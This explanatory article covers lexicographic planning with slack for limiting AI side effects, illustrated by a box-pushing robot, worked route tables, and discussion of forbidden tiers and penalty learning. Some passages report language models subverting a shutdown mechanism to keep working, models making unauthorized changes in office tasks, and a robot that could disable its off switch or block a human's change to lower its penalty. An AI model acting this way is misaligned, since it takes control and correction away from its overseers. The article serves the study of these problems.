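# Planning that puts the task first and limits side effects within a slack

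## The problem, a worked example and the basic terms

Lexicographic planning with slack is a method for deciding how an automated agent should act when its objectives differ in rank. The designer ranks the objectives and sets the slack, which is how far the agent may fall short on a higher objective to do better on a lower one. Since 2020, researchers have used the method to limit side effects, the damage an agent does to things left out of its task description. Completing the task ranks first and limiting side effects second, so the slack is how much task performance the user will give up to reduce the damage.

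A standard example, used in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), is a robot that must push a box from one place to another as quickly as possible. The robot's model of the room covers everything that affects speed, such as how the box moves and how long a push takes. It omits what happens to a rug when a box slides over it, because the designer overlooked this. The fastest path crosses a rug, so the robot dirties the rug. The robot has not malfunctioned, since this is the best plan for its objective.

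A *side effect* is an undesired change that the agent causes and that its task objective does not include. Saisubramanian and colleagues deal only with side effects that are not catastrophic and do not stop the robot from finishing its task. They include a dirty rug, for example, but not a crushed foot. They also think it is practically impossible to identify every side effect at the design stage, because agents operate in so many different settings.

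The failure is also common outside robotics. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier language models on 201 office tasks carried out through software tools, and a program checked each run for changes the user had not authorized. The models made such changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that reached the requested goal. The rate was highest for ambiguous requests, but it still averaged 8.4% on unambiguous tasks with a trap in their structure. Unlike the box-pushing robot, these models do not compute their behaviour from explicit costs, so the figures are evidence that the problem occurs but not that the remedy works.

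### The job as a planning model

The robot plans with a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model with four parts: the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state, and a cost for each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In the box-pushing experiments of Saisubramanian and colleagues, the floor is a 15-by-15 grid. A state records where the robot is, whether it is pushing the box and what type of surface it is on. The task cost is time, and every action takes one unit. A push over carpet therefore has the same task cost as a push over bare floor, even though the state records the surface.

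A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state. A *deterministic* policy names one action per state; a *randomized* policy gives probabilities and leaves the choice to chance. Since actions can have uncertain results, the cost of following a policy varies from run to run, and the planner compares policies by their averages. Suppose the wheels slip on one push in ten and the box stays put. Moving it by one cell then takes 1/0.9 pushes on average, or about 1.11. The *task value* of a policy π is the expected total task cost of following it from the start:

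$$V_1(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \gamma^3 c_3 + \dots\right]$$

The terms c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on are the task costs of successive steps, and 𝔼 is the average over everything that might happen.

The remaining symbol, γ, is the *discount factor*, a number below 1 that multiplies a cost once for each step it lies in the future. It keeps the sum finite for an agent that never stops. It also makes later minutes count for less, which matters when trading minutes for something else. Saisubramanian and colleagues set γ to 0.95, so a minute spent ten steps from now counts as 0.60 of a minute. A path of ten one-minute steps then has a task value of about 8.0 and a path of fifteen about 10.7, so the model counts a five-minute detour as 2.7 minutes. Anyone setting a slack for a discounted model has to state it in these discounted minutes. *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic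 Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, 2022) avoids this by using the stochastic shortest path problem, a variant in which the agent heads for a goal and every cost counts in full.

Some papers maximize rewards instead of minimizing costs. A reward is a cost with its sign changed, so the two formulations are equivalent. With costs, the slack is the amount by which a policy's cost may exceed the minimum.

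### Putting the rug second

To account for damage to the rug, the designer adds a second cost function, the *side-effect penalty*, which scores the damage done by each action in each state. In the box-pushing experiments, a push over one type of surface scores 10, a push over another scores 5, and anything else scores 0. Every policy then has two values, V₁ for time and V₂ for damage, and a policy that does well on one may do badly on the other.

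A *lexicographic order* settles such conflicts the way a dictionary orders words, by the first letter and, only where the first letters match, by the second. A lower-priority objective is used to rank two candidates only if they have the same values on every higher-priority one (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024, *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*). An infinitesimal gain on the first objective therefore outweighs a large gain on the second, as *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) points out.

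The strict order is nearly useless for the rug, because it ranks a 10-minute path across the rug above a path around it that takes one second longer. The damage score matters only when two paths tie exactly on time. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that lower criteria are useful only if the main problem has several optimal solutions. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that in many problems there may be no policy that is both optimal for the task and avoids side effects. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, call the strict order "too rigid" because it forbids even a tiny sacrifice on the first objective for a large gain on the second.

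If the robot puts the rug first and going round it takes ten times as long, the user may well prefer some dirt, as Saisubramanian and colleagues remark. People will accept a somewhat worse result on the task to avoid side effects, but only up to a limit, which is called the slack. The *overall slack*, δ, is the most task value that the whole policy may lose compared with the best possible policy. A slack of zero restores the strict order, with the task first. Some algorithms instead use a *per-action slack*, η, which limits how much any single choice may lose compared with the best choice in that state. A *lexicographic MDP* is an MDP with several ranked objectives and a slack on each but the last.

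### Three routes for the box

Suppose the robot has three routes. Route A runs straight across the rug, route B clips part of it, and route C goes round.

| Route | Time (minutes) | Damage | Minutes over the fastest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| C | 15 | 0 | 5 |

The fastest time of 10 and the largest detour of 5 match a slide in Saisubramanian's 2021 talk *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, where an optimum of 10 and a slack of 5 give an allowed range of 10 to 15. Each route is treated as a single action that incurs its whole cost immediately, so the discount factor has no effect.

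With no slack, the time limit is 10 minutes. Only A meets it, so the planner takes A, with damage 10, even though the model now contains the penalty. A slack of 2 raises the limit to 12 minutes. A and B both qualify, and the planner takes B because it does less damage. With a slack of 5, all three routes qualify, and the planner takes C, which does no damage.

Between those points, the deterministic answer stays the same. A slack of 4 minutes still gives B and leaves two minutes unused, because no route takes more than 12 minutes and less than 15. A randomized policy could use those minutes by sometimes taking C, since the limit applies to the average. With a deterministic policy, a user who raises the slack from 2 to 4 minutes should therefore expect the same stain on the rug.

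A slack above 5 should not change the choice either, though that depends on a tie-break. Suppose a fourth route wanders through the garden for 40 minutes and does no damage. With a slack of half an hour it qualifies, and it does as little damage as C. Saisubramanian and colleagues break such ties in favour of the task. Among policies within the slack that have the same expected penalty, they choose the one that does best on time, so the robot still takes C.

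Route C also makes the damage an *avoidable side effect*, meaning that some policy completes the task without ever causing it. If the carpet ran from wall to wall, no policy could do that, and the planner could at most find the least damaging route within the slack. The formulation covers that case without any change. In an earlier method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, as Saisubramanian and colleagues describe it, the agent instead stops work once it finds that it cannot avoid the side effects.

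### The problem in one formula

For one task and one penalty, the planner's problem is

$$\min_{\pi}\; V_2(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_1(\pi) \le V_1^* + \delta$$

where $V_1^*$ is the lowest task value that any policy achieves. In words: of all the policies whose expected task cost is at most the optimum plus the slack, find the one with the least expected damage. The planner has to solve two problems in turn, because the limit in the second depends on the answer to the first. It ignores the rug and finds the fastest policy, which gives $V_1^*$ (10 minutes for the box). Then it minimizes damage among the policies under the limit. As long as the robot can do the job at all, some policy always meets the limit, since δ is never negative and the fastest policy meets it by definition.

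Miura and colleagues give the general form for any number of ranked costs. Their version of a car-racing problem ranks the time taken to reach the finish line first, changes in the car's velocity second and entries into unsafe locations third. Every cost except the last has its own slack, and its limit is that slack plus the best value achievable within the limits on the higher-ranked costs. Tightening one limit can therefore loosen the next. Suppose we add battery use to the example in the box as a third cost and allow a slack of 7 on damage. If the slack on time is 5, the best achievable damage is 0 and the limit on damage is 7, so the choice between B and C depends on battery use. If the slack on time is only 2, C is out of reach, the best achievable damage is 7 and the limit on damage is 14, which allows route A, with its damage of 10.

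### Where the method comes from

Planning by order of preference, without a single number to optimize, began in operations research. Dynamic programming solves a many-stage problem by a recursion over its stages. In *Preference Order Dynamic Programming*, Mitten (1974) replaced the method's numerical objective with a preference relation and gave conditions under which the recursion still yields an optimal sequence of decisions. The intended uses included public projects that run over many periods, where a simple cost or benefit figure is inadequate, and Mitten imagined a computer laying out the alternatives at each stage for a person to pick from. Wray and colleagues recount that Sobel extended the model from finite to infinite horizons in 1975.

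Gábor and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy by trial and error. Their example is Leibniz's ass, which stands midway between two plates of food. If it walks to one, someone may steal the other, and since it cannot bear to lose either, it never moves and starves. Gábor and colleagues count food only up to the amount that keeps the animal alive, and then minimize stolen plates. All policies that feed it enough tie on the first criterion, so the agent chooses among them by the number of stolen plates. Tercan and Prabhu describe this kind of limit as a threshold beyond which the user is indifferent to further gains.

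A threshold resembles a slack but behaves differently when the job changes. When the fastest route for the box takes 10 minutes, a threshold of 15 minutes and a slack of 5 both allow 15 minutes. If the box is further away and the fastest route takes 14 minutes, the threshold leaves one minute for sparing the rug, while the slack still leaves five.

Mouaddib (2004), in *Multi-objective decision-theoretic path planning*, modelled path planning as an MDP with a value for each objective, for cases where a single numerical measure is hard to find. According to Wray and colleagues, that model ordered the objectives strictly. In 2015 they added slack and let the order depend on the state. They tested this on a car that can drive itself only on main roads. When the driver is attentive, travel time comes first, with a slack of 10 seconds to favour roads where the car can take over. When the driver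 is tired, sparing the driver comes first. On real street data for the area north of Boston Common, the computed policy took a more direct route with an attentive driver and a longer, self-driven one with a tired driver. Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, developed this idea further by letting each context have its own ranking and reward functions.

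The application to side effects dates from 2020, when *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, made the task the first objective of a lexicographic MDP and the side-effect penalty the second. Wray's driver could specify both objectives in advance, but the box-pushing robot cannot, because its designer left out the rug's value. The robot has to learn the penalty after it starts work, from human feedback or its own exploration, and then plan again within the slack. The 2022 article keeps this scheme and adds a second, in which a person makes small changes to the surroundings, such as rolling up the rug, while the robot's model stays the same.

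## Deciding whether the task should come first

The same planning method would work if keeping the rug clean ranked first and finishing quickly ranked second, so someone has to choose the order. Saisubramanian and colleagues give three reasons for putting the task first. They are concerned with jobs where the user cares more about the task than about the side effects. The two objectives may also come in different units, such as the minutes it takes to push a box and the cost of cleaning a rug. Finally, the usual alternative, adding the two together with a weight, takes a lot of tuning and may give no guarantee about how well the agent does the task.

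The points about units and tuning favour ranking the objectives over summing them, whichever comes first. A planner that put the rug first would also keep minutes separate from cleaning bills, and its guarantee would apply to the rug. Only the user's priorities, among the reasons listed, support putting the task first, and on that point Saisubramanian and colleagues are just describing the cases they chose to study.

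Their article also provides the basis for a better argument, which concerns how much the designer knows. The designer built and tested the task model, whereas the robot learns the side-effect penalty later, from patchy feedback. If the task comes first, an error in the penalty can worsen task performance by no more than the slack. For example, if the robot wrongly concludes that pushing a box scratches the tiles, a slack of 5 minutes means it wastes at most 5 minutes on a detour. If avoiding side effects comes first, the same mistake could send it through the garden for 40 minutes or stop it from delivering the box at all.

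There is little evidence on what users want. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite research with human subjects by Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein (2021), which found users generally willing to make small changes to their surroundings to reduce side effects. But a change such as rolling up a rug takes the robot no time, so we can't infer much from this finding about how many minutes people would give up to keep the rug clean. The penalty function in the 2022 article includes a parameter for the user's tolerance, so two households with identical rugs can have different penalties and routes.

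### When the damage is an injury

Saisubramanian and colleagues intend their method only for mild side effects. The worst events in their experiments are pushing a box over the most sensitive type of floor and a car splashing a pedestrian with puddle water. They also assume that a side effect always happens when the agent takes a given action in a given state. When it happens only sometimes, they suggest using the average penalty, which is reasonable for stains but a bad idea for rare accidents. An injury scored at 10,000 points that happens once in a thousand runs averages 10 points per run, the same as dirtying the rug every time.

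A small change to the box example shows why the restriction to mild damage matters. A child has fallen asleep on the rug, in the path of route A (10 minutes). Routes B (12 minutes) and C (15 minutes) miss the child. The designer has scored an injury at 1,000 points, and the user has set a slack of 1 minute. The time limit is therefore 11 minutes, and the robot takes route A because it is the only route that meets the limit.

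Raising the score to a million points changes nothing, because the planner rejects B and C for being slow before it compares any damage. A slack of 2 minutes would save the child, but only because B takes 12 minutes. No single slack works for both children and rugs, because if it is large enough to avoid an injury in every room, the robot will also spend an hour going round a doormat.

The repair is to add a tier above the task. The designer lists forbidden outcomes, and the planner considers only policies that never cause one. Call this set Π_ok. The task comes next, with its slack, and mild side effects come last:

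$$\min_{\pi \in \Pi_{ok}} V_2(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_1(\pi) \le \min_{\pi' \in \Pi_{ok}} V_1(\pi') + \delta$$

In the example, the planner first rules out route A. The fastest remaining route is B, so a slack of 1 minute gives a limit of 13 minutes, and the robot takes B and soils part of the rug. The slack has to be added to the fastest *permitted* time. If it were added to route A's 10 minutes, the limit would be 11 and no permitted route would qualify.

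Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, propose the same first step for AI assistants. The system filters its possible actions through the hard constraints that apply, such as privacy or legality, and then picks the best remaining action according to softer preferences such as helpfulness and style. Helpfulness cannot make up for a privacy violation. If no action survives the filter, or the system cannot tell which constraints apply, it may have to ask for clarification, refuse or pass the matter to a person. A robot that finds the child lying in the only doorway should likewise stop and call someone. Stopping would be useless if the only obstacle were a wall-to-wall carpet, so the designer has to keep harm to the child and damage to the carpet in separate tiers.

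Zhou and colleagues offer a framework without an algorithm or an experiment. They acknowledge that constraints that are too broad make the system refuse harmless requests, and that ones that are too narrow keep the protection from switching on when it should.

A forbidden tier has two further difficulties. First, outcomes are uncertain, and if every push carries some tiny chance of hitting somebody, the only policy in Π_ok is to stand still. In practice the designer has to set a tolerable probability, and the top tier then becomes a cap on expected harm, as in a constrained MDP. Second, someone has to list the forbidden outcomes in advance, because the robot can learn by damaging rugs but shouldn't learn by injuring children. The list will have gaps, though injuries to people are easier to foresee than whether a householder will mind damage to a rug.

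### Putting human control above the task

Keeping the off switch working is, like avoiding injury, a candidate for ranking above the task. If someone switches off a task-first robot halfway through a delivery, the box never arrives, and no ordinary slack covers that failure. So if the robot can disable the switch, and its model includes the chance that someone will press it, the ranking favours disabling the switch.

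Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe an experiment in which language models were told they would be shut down. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to continue their tasks. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions and is supposed to take priority over what a user types.

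Benavoli and colleagues then ask what sort of preferences would rule this out. Suppose the robot adds up a value for the task and a value for its response to the switch. The value of shutting down has to depend on what the person says, since a robot that always prefers to be off is useless and one that always prefers to be on will resist. Even then, a fixed value for obedience fails if the task is valuable enough. If obeying is worth 100 units, the robot will disobey for a task worth 101. Ruling out evasion for every task would require obedience to be worth infinitely more than the task, which is impossible with ordinary numbers because enough copies of any small quantity will exceed any large one. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a lexicographic order, which gives the shutdown instruction priority over everything else the robot is helping with.

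Microsoft has taken a similar position for its own models. In September 2026 it opened public consultation on Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page draft meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The code takes precedence over users' preferences and any particular task, according to *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей* (Сизов, 2026). It sets absolute limits, including a ban on cyberattacks, and forbids models to use deception, collusion or similar means to escape human control. They also may not resist shutdown or hide their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). The code is a written policy for training models and does not involve a planner. It is evidence of where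 one large developer wants the task to rank, but not of whether training can make a model keep to that ranking.

### Putting low impact above the task

All of these proposals rank avoiding mild side effects last or do not mention it. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead puts the task last of five objectives. The first four, in order, are deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth and having little impact on the world. The aim is *corrigibility*, meaning that a system stays open to correction and shutdown.

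Nayebi's basic setting is a one-round game. The assistant sees only part of the situation and can act immediately, which disables the off switch, wait for a person to approve the action, or shut itself down. It scores +1 on deference for waiting and −1 for either other move. To measure impact, Nayebi averages how much the assistant's move changes the prospects for each of a set of side goals, such as keeping the power supply intact.

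The assistant maximizes a single weighted sum of the five scores, and the weights lie so far apart that the sum behaves like a ranking. This works only because the scores have limits. Task usefulness lies between −B and B, so it can change by at most 2B. Write α₄ for the weight on impact and α₅ for the weight on the task. Nayebi requires

$$\alpha_4 \, |c_{min}| > 2B\,\alpha_5$$

If |c_min| is the smallest impact that counts, even that much impact costs more than the whole range of task usefulness can repay.

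The same arithmetic applies to the box. Routes A, B and C differ by at most 5 minutes, and any two of them differ by at least 3 points of damage, so a weight above 5/3 of a minute per point reproduces the ranking that puts the rug first. If we add a route through the garden that takes 40 minutes and does no damage, the times differ by up to 30 minutes, and the weight has to be above 10 to guarantee that ranking. Without a limit on route time, no weight would be large enough to guarantee it.

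Nayebi proves that with suitable weights every optimal assistant waits for the person whenever waiting is possible. It also keeps the off switch working, sends only true messages, chooses the move with the least impact, and pursues the task only as far as these priorities allow. But corrigibility does not by itself make an assistant beneficial. Nayebi guarantees benefit only by assuming an attentive overseer who switches the assistant off whenever stopping is better on average than going ahead.

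Pausing for approval is a small burden when an agent could disable its own off switch, but it would be maddening with a robot that pushes boxes all day. Strictly ranking side effects above the task causes a worse problem when damage is unavoidable. If the carpet runs from wall to wall, a robot that ranks the carpet first and may choose to do nothing will leave the box where it is, because standing still does no damage. The choice between the two orders seems to depend on which failure the user could not tolerate. The task should come first if the worst unlisted side effect is a stain, but there is a stronger case for putting low impact first if that side effect could be grave, especially if nobody can say how grave.

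### Preferences without an exchange rate

The argument for a ranking has so far been practical, but *Beyond Scalar Rewards* approaches it from the theory of rational choice. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that if someone's preferences between gambles obey four axioms, the person acts as if maximizing the average of a single number. The axioms are completeness (the person can compare any two gambles), transitivity (the comparisons do not go in circles), independence (mixing the same third gamble into both options does not change which is better), and continuity.

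Continuity is the axiom that matters here. Take three outcomes for the box, from best to worst: delivery in 10 minutes, delivery in 15 minutes, and an injured child. Continuity requires some probability of injury at which the user is indifferent between a certain delivery in 15 minutes and a gamble that either delivers in 10 minutes or injures the child. A user who refuses the gamble at every probability of injury above zero, however small, violates the axiom. Hausner showed in 1954 that without continuity, a person who satisfies the other three axioms acts as if maximizing a list of numbers in lexicographic order.

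*Beyond Scalar Rewards* adds an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of a critically unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than any gamble among safe ones. The list then has exactly two entries. The first depends only on the probability of staying safe, and the second is the expected reward given safety. The paper extends the result to sequences of decisions by assuming that past events do not change the ranking of future ones. With discounting, some deterministic policy is then always optimal from every starting state, as in an ordinary MDP.

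This supports the forbidden tier, at least for people who refuse every exchange. I would guess few do, since parents drive their children to school despite the risk. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* acknowledges that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that cannot be traded off against each other, and that such cases may be less common in practice. The rug and the clock are clearly not such a case, because a user who sets a slack of 5 minutes has already agreed to trade time for a clean rug.

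The theorem does not cover the slack either. With a slack of 3 minutes and all three routes open, the limit is 13 minutes and the robot takes B. If route A closes, which the robot was not going to use, the fastest time becomes 12 minutes, the limit rises to 15, and the robot switches to C. No fixed ranking of the routes, whether by one number or by several, can produce that switch, because closing A does not change how B and C compare. With a fixed threshold of 13 minutes, the robot would still take B. Some users may find the switch sensible because they think of the slack as extra time over whatever is possible that day, but the axioms do not justify it.

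### Orders that change with the state

The ranking of objectives can differ between states. The lexicographic MDP of Wray and colleagues lets the designer divide the states into groups and give each group its own ranking, as in their example of attentive and tired drivers. Saisubramanian and colleagues use the same model with a single group, so the task comes first in every state. Someone with an antique carpet in the dining room might prefer two groups, with protecting the carpet ranked first in that room and speed ranked first elsewhere.

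Switching the order of objectives between groups of states makes the computation harder. The algorithm repeatedly updates the value of each state until the values stop changing. With several rankings, a new choice in one group changes the values that another group relies on, so the values might never settle. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* reports that Wray and colleagues proved their algorithm converges, assuming every objective has some slack.

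Rustagi and colleagues object that the 2015 model gives no principled way to draw the groups and no way to resolve conflicts between them. A conflict can trap the robot in a loop. Suppose that saving time has priority when the robot is off the carpet, so it pushes the box straight onto the carpet. Once it is there, protecting the carpet has priority, and the least damaging way off is back over the near edge. The robot repeats these moves forever, never delivering the box and making the carpet dirtier each time.

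Rustagi and colleagues' planner first computes a separate policy for each context, as if that context covered the whole map. It then combines them by using, in each state, the policy for that state's context. If a state belongs to several contexts, the planner uses the policy for the one the designer ranked most important. It then follows the combined policy from every state and flags any state with no chance of reaching the goal. If it finds such a conflict, it recomputes the policy for the least important context involved, holding the more important ones fixed, and moves up the ranking until no conflict remains. Rustagi and colleagues prove that this finds a policy without conflicts if one exists.

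The tests used three simulated settings. In one, an underwater robot collects chemical samples. Its priorities are normally its task, then avoiding damage to coral, then saving battery power, but when it carries a sample near coral, avoiding damage comes first. The other two settings are a warehouse robot and a partly self-driving taxi. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal, over 100 trials in five versions of each setting.

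| Method | Underwater robot | Warehouse | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic MDP adapted to several contexts | 39.2 | 28.3 | 88.7 |
| Neural network with adjustable weights | 62.4 | 94.1 | 98.6 |
| Contextual planner without conflict repair | 88.4 | 83.0 | 95.2 |
| Contextual planner with conflict repair | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, with contexts inferred from demonstrations | 97.2 | 96.4 | 62.8 |

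Conflict repair also mattered for a small wheeled robot in a mock warehouse, which never reached its goal without it. However, the perfect scores depend on the planner knowing the context of every state. When it had to infer the contexts from ten expert demonstrations, success in the taxi setting fell to 62.8%, with a wide spread between runs. The combined policies still contained no conflicts, but that means only that each state has some chance of reaching the goal.

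An error of this kind is more serious when one of the contexts exists to protect people. Zhou and colleagues point out that if an AI assistant mistakes a high-risk request for a low-risk one, the constraints meant for high-risk requests may never apply.

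## Writing the model and learning the side-effect penalty

Once the objectives are ordered, the planner needs a side-effect penalty to minimize, but nobody has written one for the box-pushing case. Saisubramanian and colleagues have the robot learn a penalty and then attach it to the task model, which they otherwise leave unchanged.

### The augmented model

They call the result an *augmented MDP*. In terms of costs, it is

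$$M = \langle S,\ A,\ T,\ [C_1, C_2],\ o,\ \delta \rangle$$

The states S, the actions A, the transition probabilities T and the task cost C₁ come unchanged from the robot's original model. C₂ is the side-effect penalty, o is the order that ranks C₁ above C₂, and δ is the slack.

C₂ starts at 0 for all three routes and becomes 10, 7 and 0 once the robot has learned about the rug. C₁ stays at 10, 12 and 15 minutes.

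Keeping the two functions separate protects the task model from mistakes in the penalty. If the designer instead counted each point of damage as one minute and stored only the totals of 20, 19 and 15, the planner could not recover route A's time of 10 minutes, which it needs to apply a slack. A false report that route C scratches the tiles, scored at 40 points, would also make C look like a 55-minute route. With two functions, the error stays in C₂, and C₁ still gives 15 minutes for route C.

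Saisubramanian and colleagues say the separation also makes the trade-off easier for users to understand and control. They add that changing the reward function of a system already in use requires extensive testing, because the change could bring new risks. A careful owner would still watch the robot's first few runs after it learns a penalty, because its routes change, but the earlier tests of how long each push takes remain valid.

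Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, state two assumptions behind this design. The first is that the best policy for the task in the robot's model is also the best in the real world. If it isn't, the slack is measured from the wrong optimum. The second is that side effects correlate with features the state already records. The robot can learn to avoid the rug only if something in its state distinguishes rug from bare floor.

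### Damage from one action and damage from a whole run

C₂ gives a number to each action in each state, which limits the damage it can describe. Saisubramanian and colleagues define side effects more broadly, in terms of a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions in a run. A function gives the probability that a trajectory causes a side effect in a particular environment. A *Markovian* side effect is the special case where the trajectory is a single action and the effect appears immediately, as when the box first touches a clean rug. If all the damage is like that, the damage of a run is a sum:

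$$\text{damage}(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_n,a_n)=\sum_{t=1}^{n} C_2(s_t,a_t)$$

Other damage depends on what happened earlier in the run. In *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues use the example of a car that drives fast through puddles, which the passenger may put up with once or twice but not all the way home. In their version of box-pushing, the damage is mild if the robot dirties up to 25% of the rug and severe if it dirties more.

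No additive penalty can reproduce that rule. Suppose a rug has 20 cells, and mild damage scores 5 and severe damage 10. One dirty cell scores 5, whichever cell it is, so C₂ must assign 5 to each cell. The penalty for five dirty cells is then 25, but the rule scores them at 5, because five cells are exactly a quarter of the rug, which still counts as mild damage.

The obvious fix is to include the damage so far in the state. For the rug, the state would have to include which cells are already dirty, because a second push over the same cell dirties nothing new. Twenty cells can be clean or dirty in 2²⁰ combinations, so each original state becomes about a million states. Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023), in *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, warn that such an expansion can make the agent's main task hard to compute. The designer also doesn't know before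 deployment what the state should include.

Srivastava and colleagues have the agent learn a small memory instead. People label whole runs as harmless, mild or severe, and an algorithm fits a *finite state controller*, which moves between a handful of internal nodes according to the main features of each step and gives a category when the run ends. In box-pushing, an eight-node controller fitted to 75 labelled runs correctly classified 91.4% of 305 new ones. The planner then works with pairs of a node and a state, so it has eight times as many states to handle.

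With a slack of 20%, the new planner caused no damage in box-pushing, while the older lexicographic planner, which uses an additive penalty, still caused severe damage in about 95% of runs. With a slack of 15%, the new planner found no acceptable policy. The additive penalty accounts for only part of the gap between the planners. The older planner also did badly on single-action damage because of how it divides the slack among actions.

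Low and colleagues train a neural network to classify whole runs. They argue that experts find it easier to sort runs into categories such as mild and moderate than to come up with a numerical penalty for each. The 2022 method requires those numerical penalties, and its learning part covers only damage that follows a single action.

### Penalties that need no feedback

Saisubramanian and colleagues get C₂ from feedback, but a designer could also derive a penalty from the state of the world. For example, the penalty could measure how far the agent has moved the world from a *baseline state*, such as the starting state or the state that would have resulted from doing nothing. Researchers call such a penalty an *impact regularizer*. With this approach, people don't have to answer questions, but the agent may also be penalized for changes they welcome. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite *Challenges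 for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) for the difficulties: behaviour is sensitive to the choice of baseline and to the measure of distance, and the agent has to know how its environment works.

The choice of baseline matters when other people can also change the environment. Suppose the householder replaces the rug while the robot is working. If the penalty measures distance from the starting state, the robot can reduce its penalty by preventing the replacement. If the baseline is what would have happened had the robot done nothing, the new rug is part of the baseline and the robot isn't penalized for it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* also uses a do-nothing baseline, but it penalizes the agent for losing the ability to complete possible future tasks, except those that would have become impossible anyway.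 The paper proves that this removes the incentive to interfere when actions have deterministic outcomes.

A designer can also count changed facts. In *symbolic planning*, a state is a list of the facts that are true, and each action adds some facts and deletes others. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues define a side effect as any fact that has changed by the end of the plan when the goal did not require the change. They look for the plan that reaches the goal with the fewest side effects. Suppose the facts for the box include "the middle of the rug is clean" and "the edge of the rug is clean". Route A makes both false, B makes one false and C leaves both true, so the count ranks the routes in the same order as the damage scores. Every route also makes "the box is by the window" false, which adds one to each count.

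Because the count treats all facts alike, a smashed vase counts as much as a lamp left on. Klassen and colleagues therefore also count the goals that other agents can no longer reach. In one of their tests, a robot truck leaks oil on every cell it touches, and animals cannot cross the oil. The ordinary plan changed 17 facts and blocked all three of the animal goals tested. The plan that changed the fewest facts changed 13 but still blocked all three goals. A plan chosen to preserve the animals' goals blocked only one, but finding it took 38 seconds instead of half a second.

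Their planner penalizes side effects but not ordinary actions, so it has no counterpart to the slack. It would rate the 40-minute route through the garden the same as route C. A task-first planner could apply the same count as a penalty at the end of the run and limit the extra time as before. The penalty can wait until the end because the count depends only on the final list of facts.

### How the robot learns the penalty

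In the learning method of Saisubramanian and colleagues, the robot collects data about side effects, trains a predictor on the data, and plans again with the predicted penalty and the slack. They compare several ways of collecting the data. Each has a *budget* that limits the number of queries or feedback signals or, if the robot explores alone, the number of practice runs.

With *random queries*, the robot picks a state and an action at random, never repeating a pair, and a person gives the exact penalty. Saisubramanian and colleagues treat this as an ideal, because people can seldom give an exact penalty for an arbitrary push.

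With *approval*, the person only accepts or rejects the randomly chosen action. The robot records a penalty of 0 for an accepted action and a fixed penalty k for a rejected one. In the experiments, k is the largest penalty in the problem. A strict judge rejects every action that does damage, and a lenient judge rejects only those that do severe damage.

With *corrections*, the robot carries out its fastest policy while the person watches. If the robot is about to do something unacceptable, the person stops it and names a better action or, if every action does damage, the least harmful one. The robot then records a penalty of 0 for the named action and k for every other action in that state. If the person doesn't intervene, the robot records a penalty of 0 for the action it took.

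With *demonstrations*, the person performs the whole task a limited number of times. The robot compares each step with its own policy. It records k for its own action where the two differ and 0 where they agree. It uses the demonstrations only as evidence about side effects and does not copy them.

In *exploration*, the robot tries actions and receives a penalty signal after each one. It takes a random action with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, depending on the setting, and otherwise follows its fastest policy. The experiments used a simulator because exploring on a real road can be dangerous. The robot learns only C₂ this way, and the planner still computes the final policy.

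Each method distorts the penalty differently, which affects the choice of route. In the table, k is 10, the lenient judge considers 7 points of damage mild, and the person giving corrections names route C.

| Feedback | Learned penalty for A, B, C | Route with slack 2 | Route with slack 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random queries | 10, 7, 0 | B | C |
| Strict approval | 10, 10, 0 | A | C |
| Lenient approval | 10, 0, 0 | B | B |
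| Corrections | 10, 10, 0 | A | C |

Under strict approval the robot can't tell A and B apart. With a slack of 2 minutes it therefore takes A, the faster of the two, and dirties the rug as much as possible. Under lenient approval B looks harmless, so the robot never goes round by C, however much slack the user allows. The corrections fail at a slack of 2 because the person named a route that the slack rules out. Someone who knew the limit would have named B, and the robot would have taken it.

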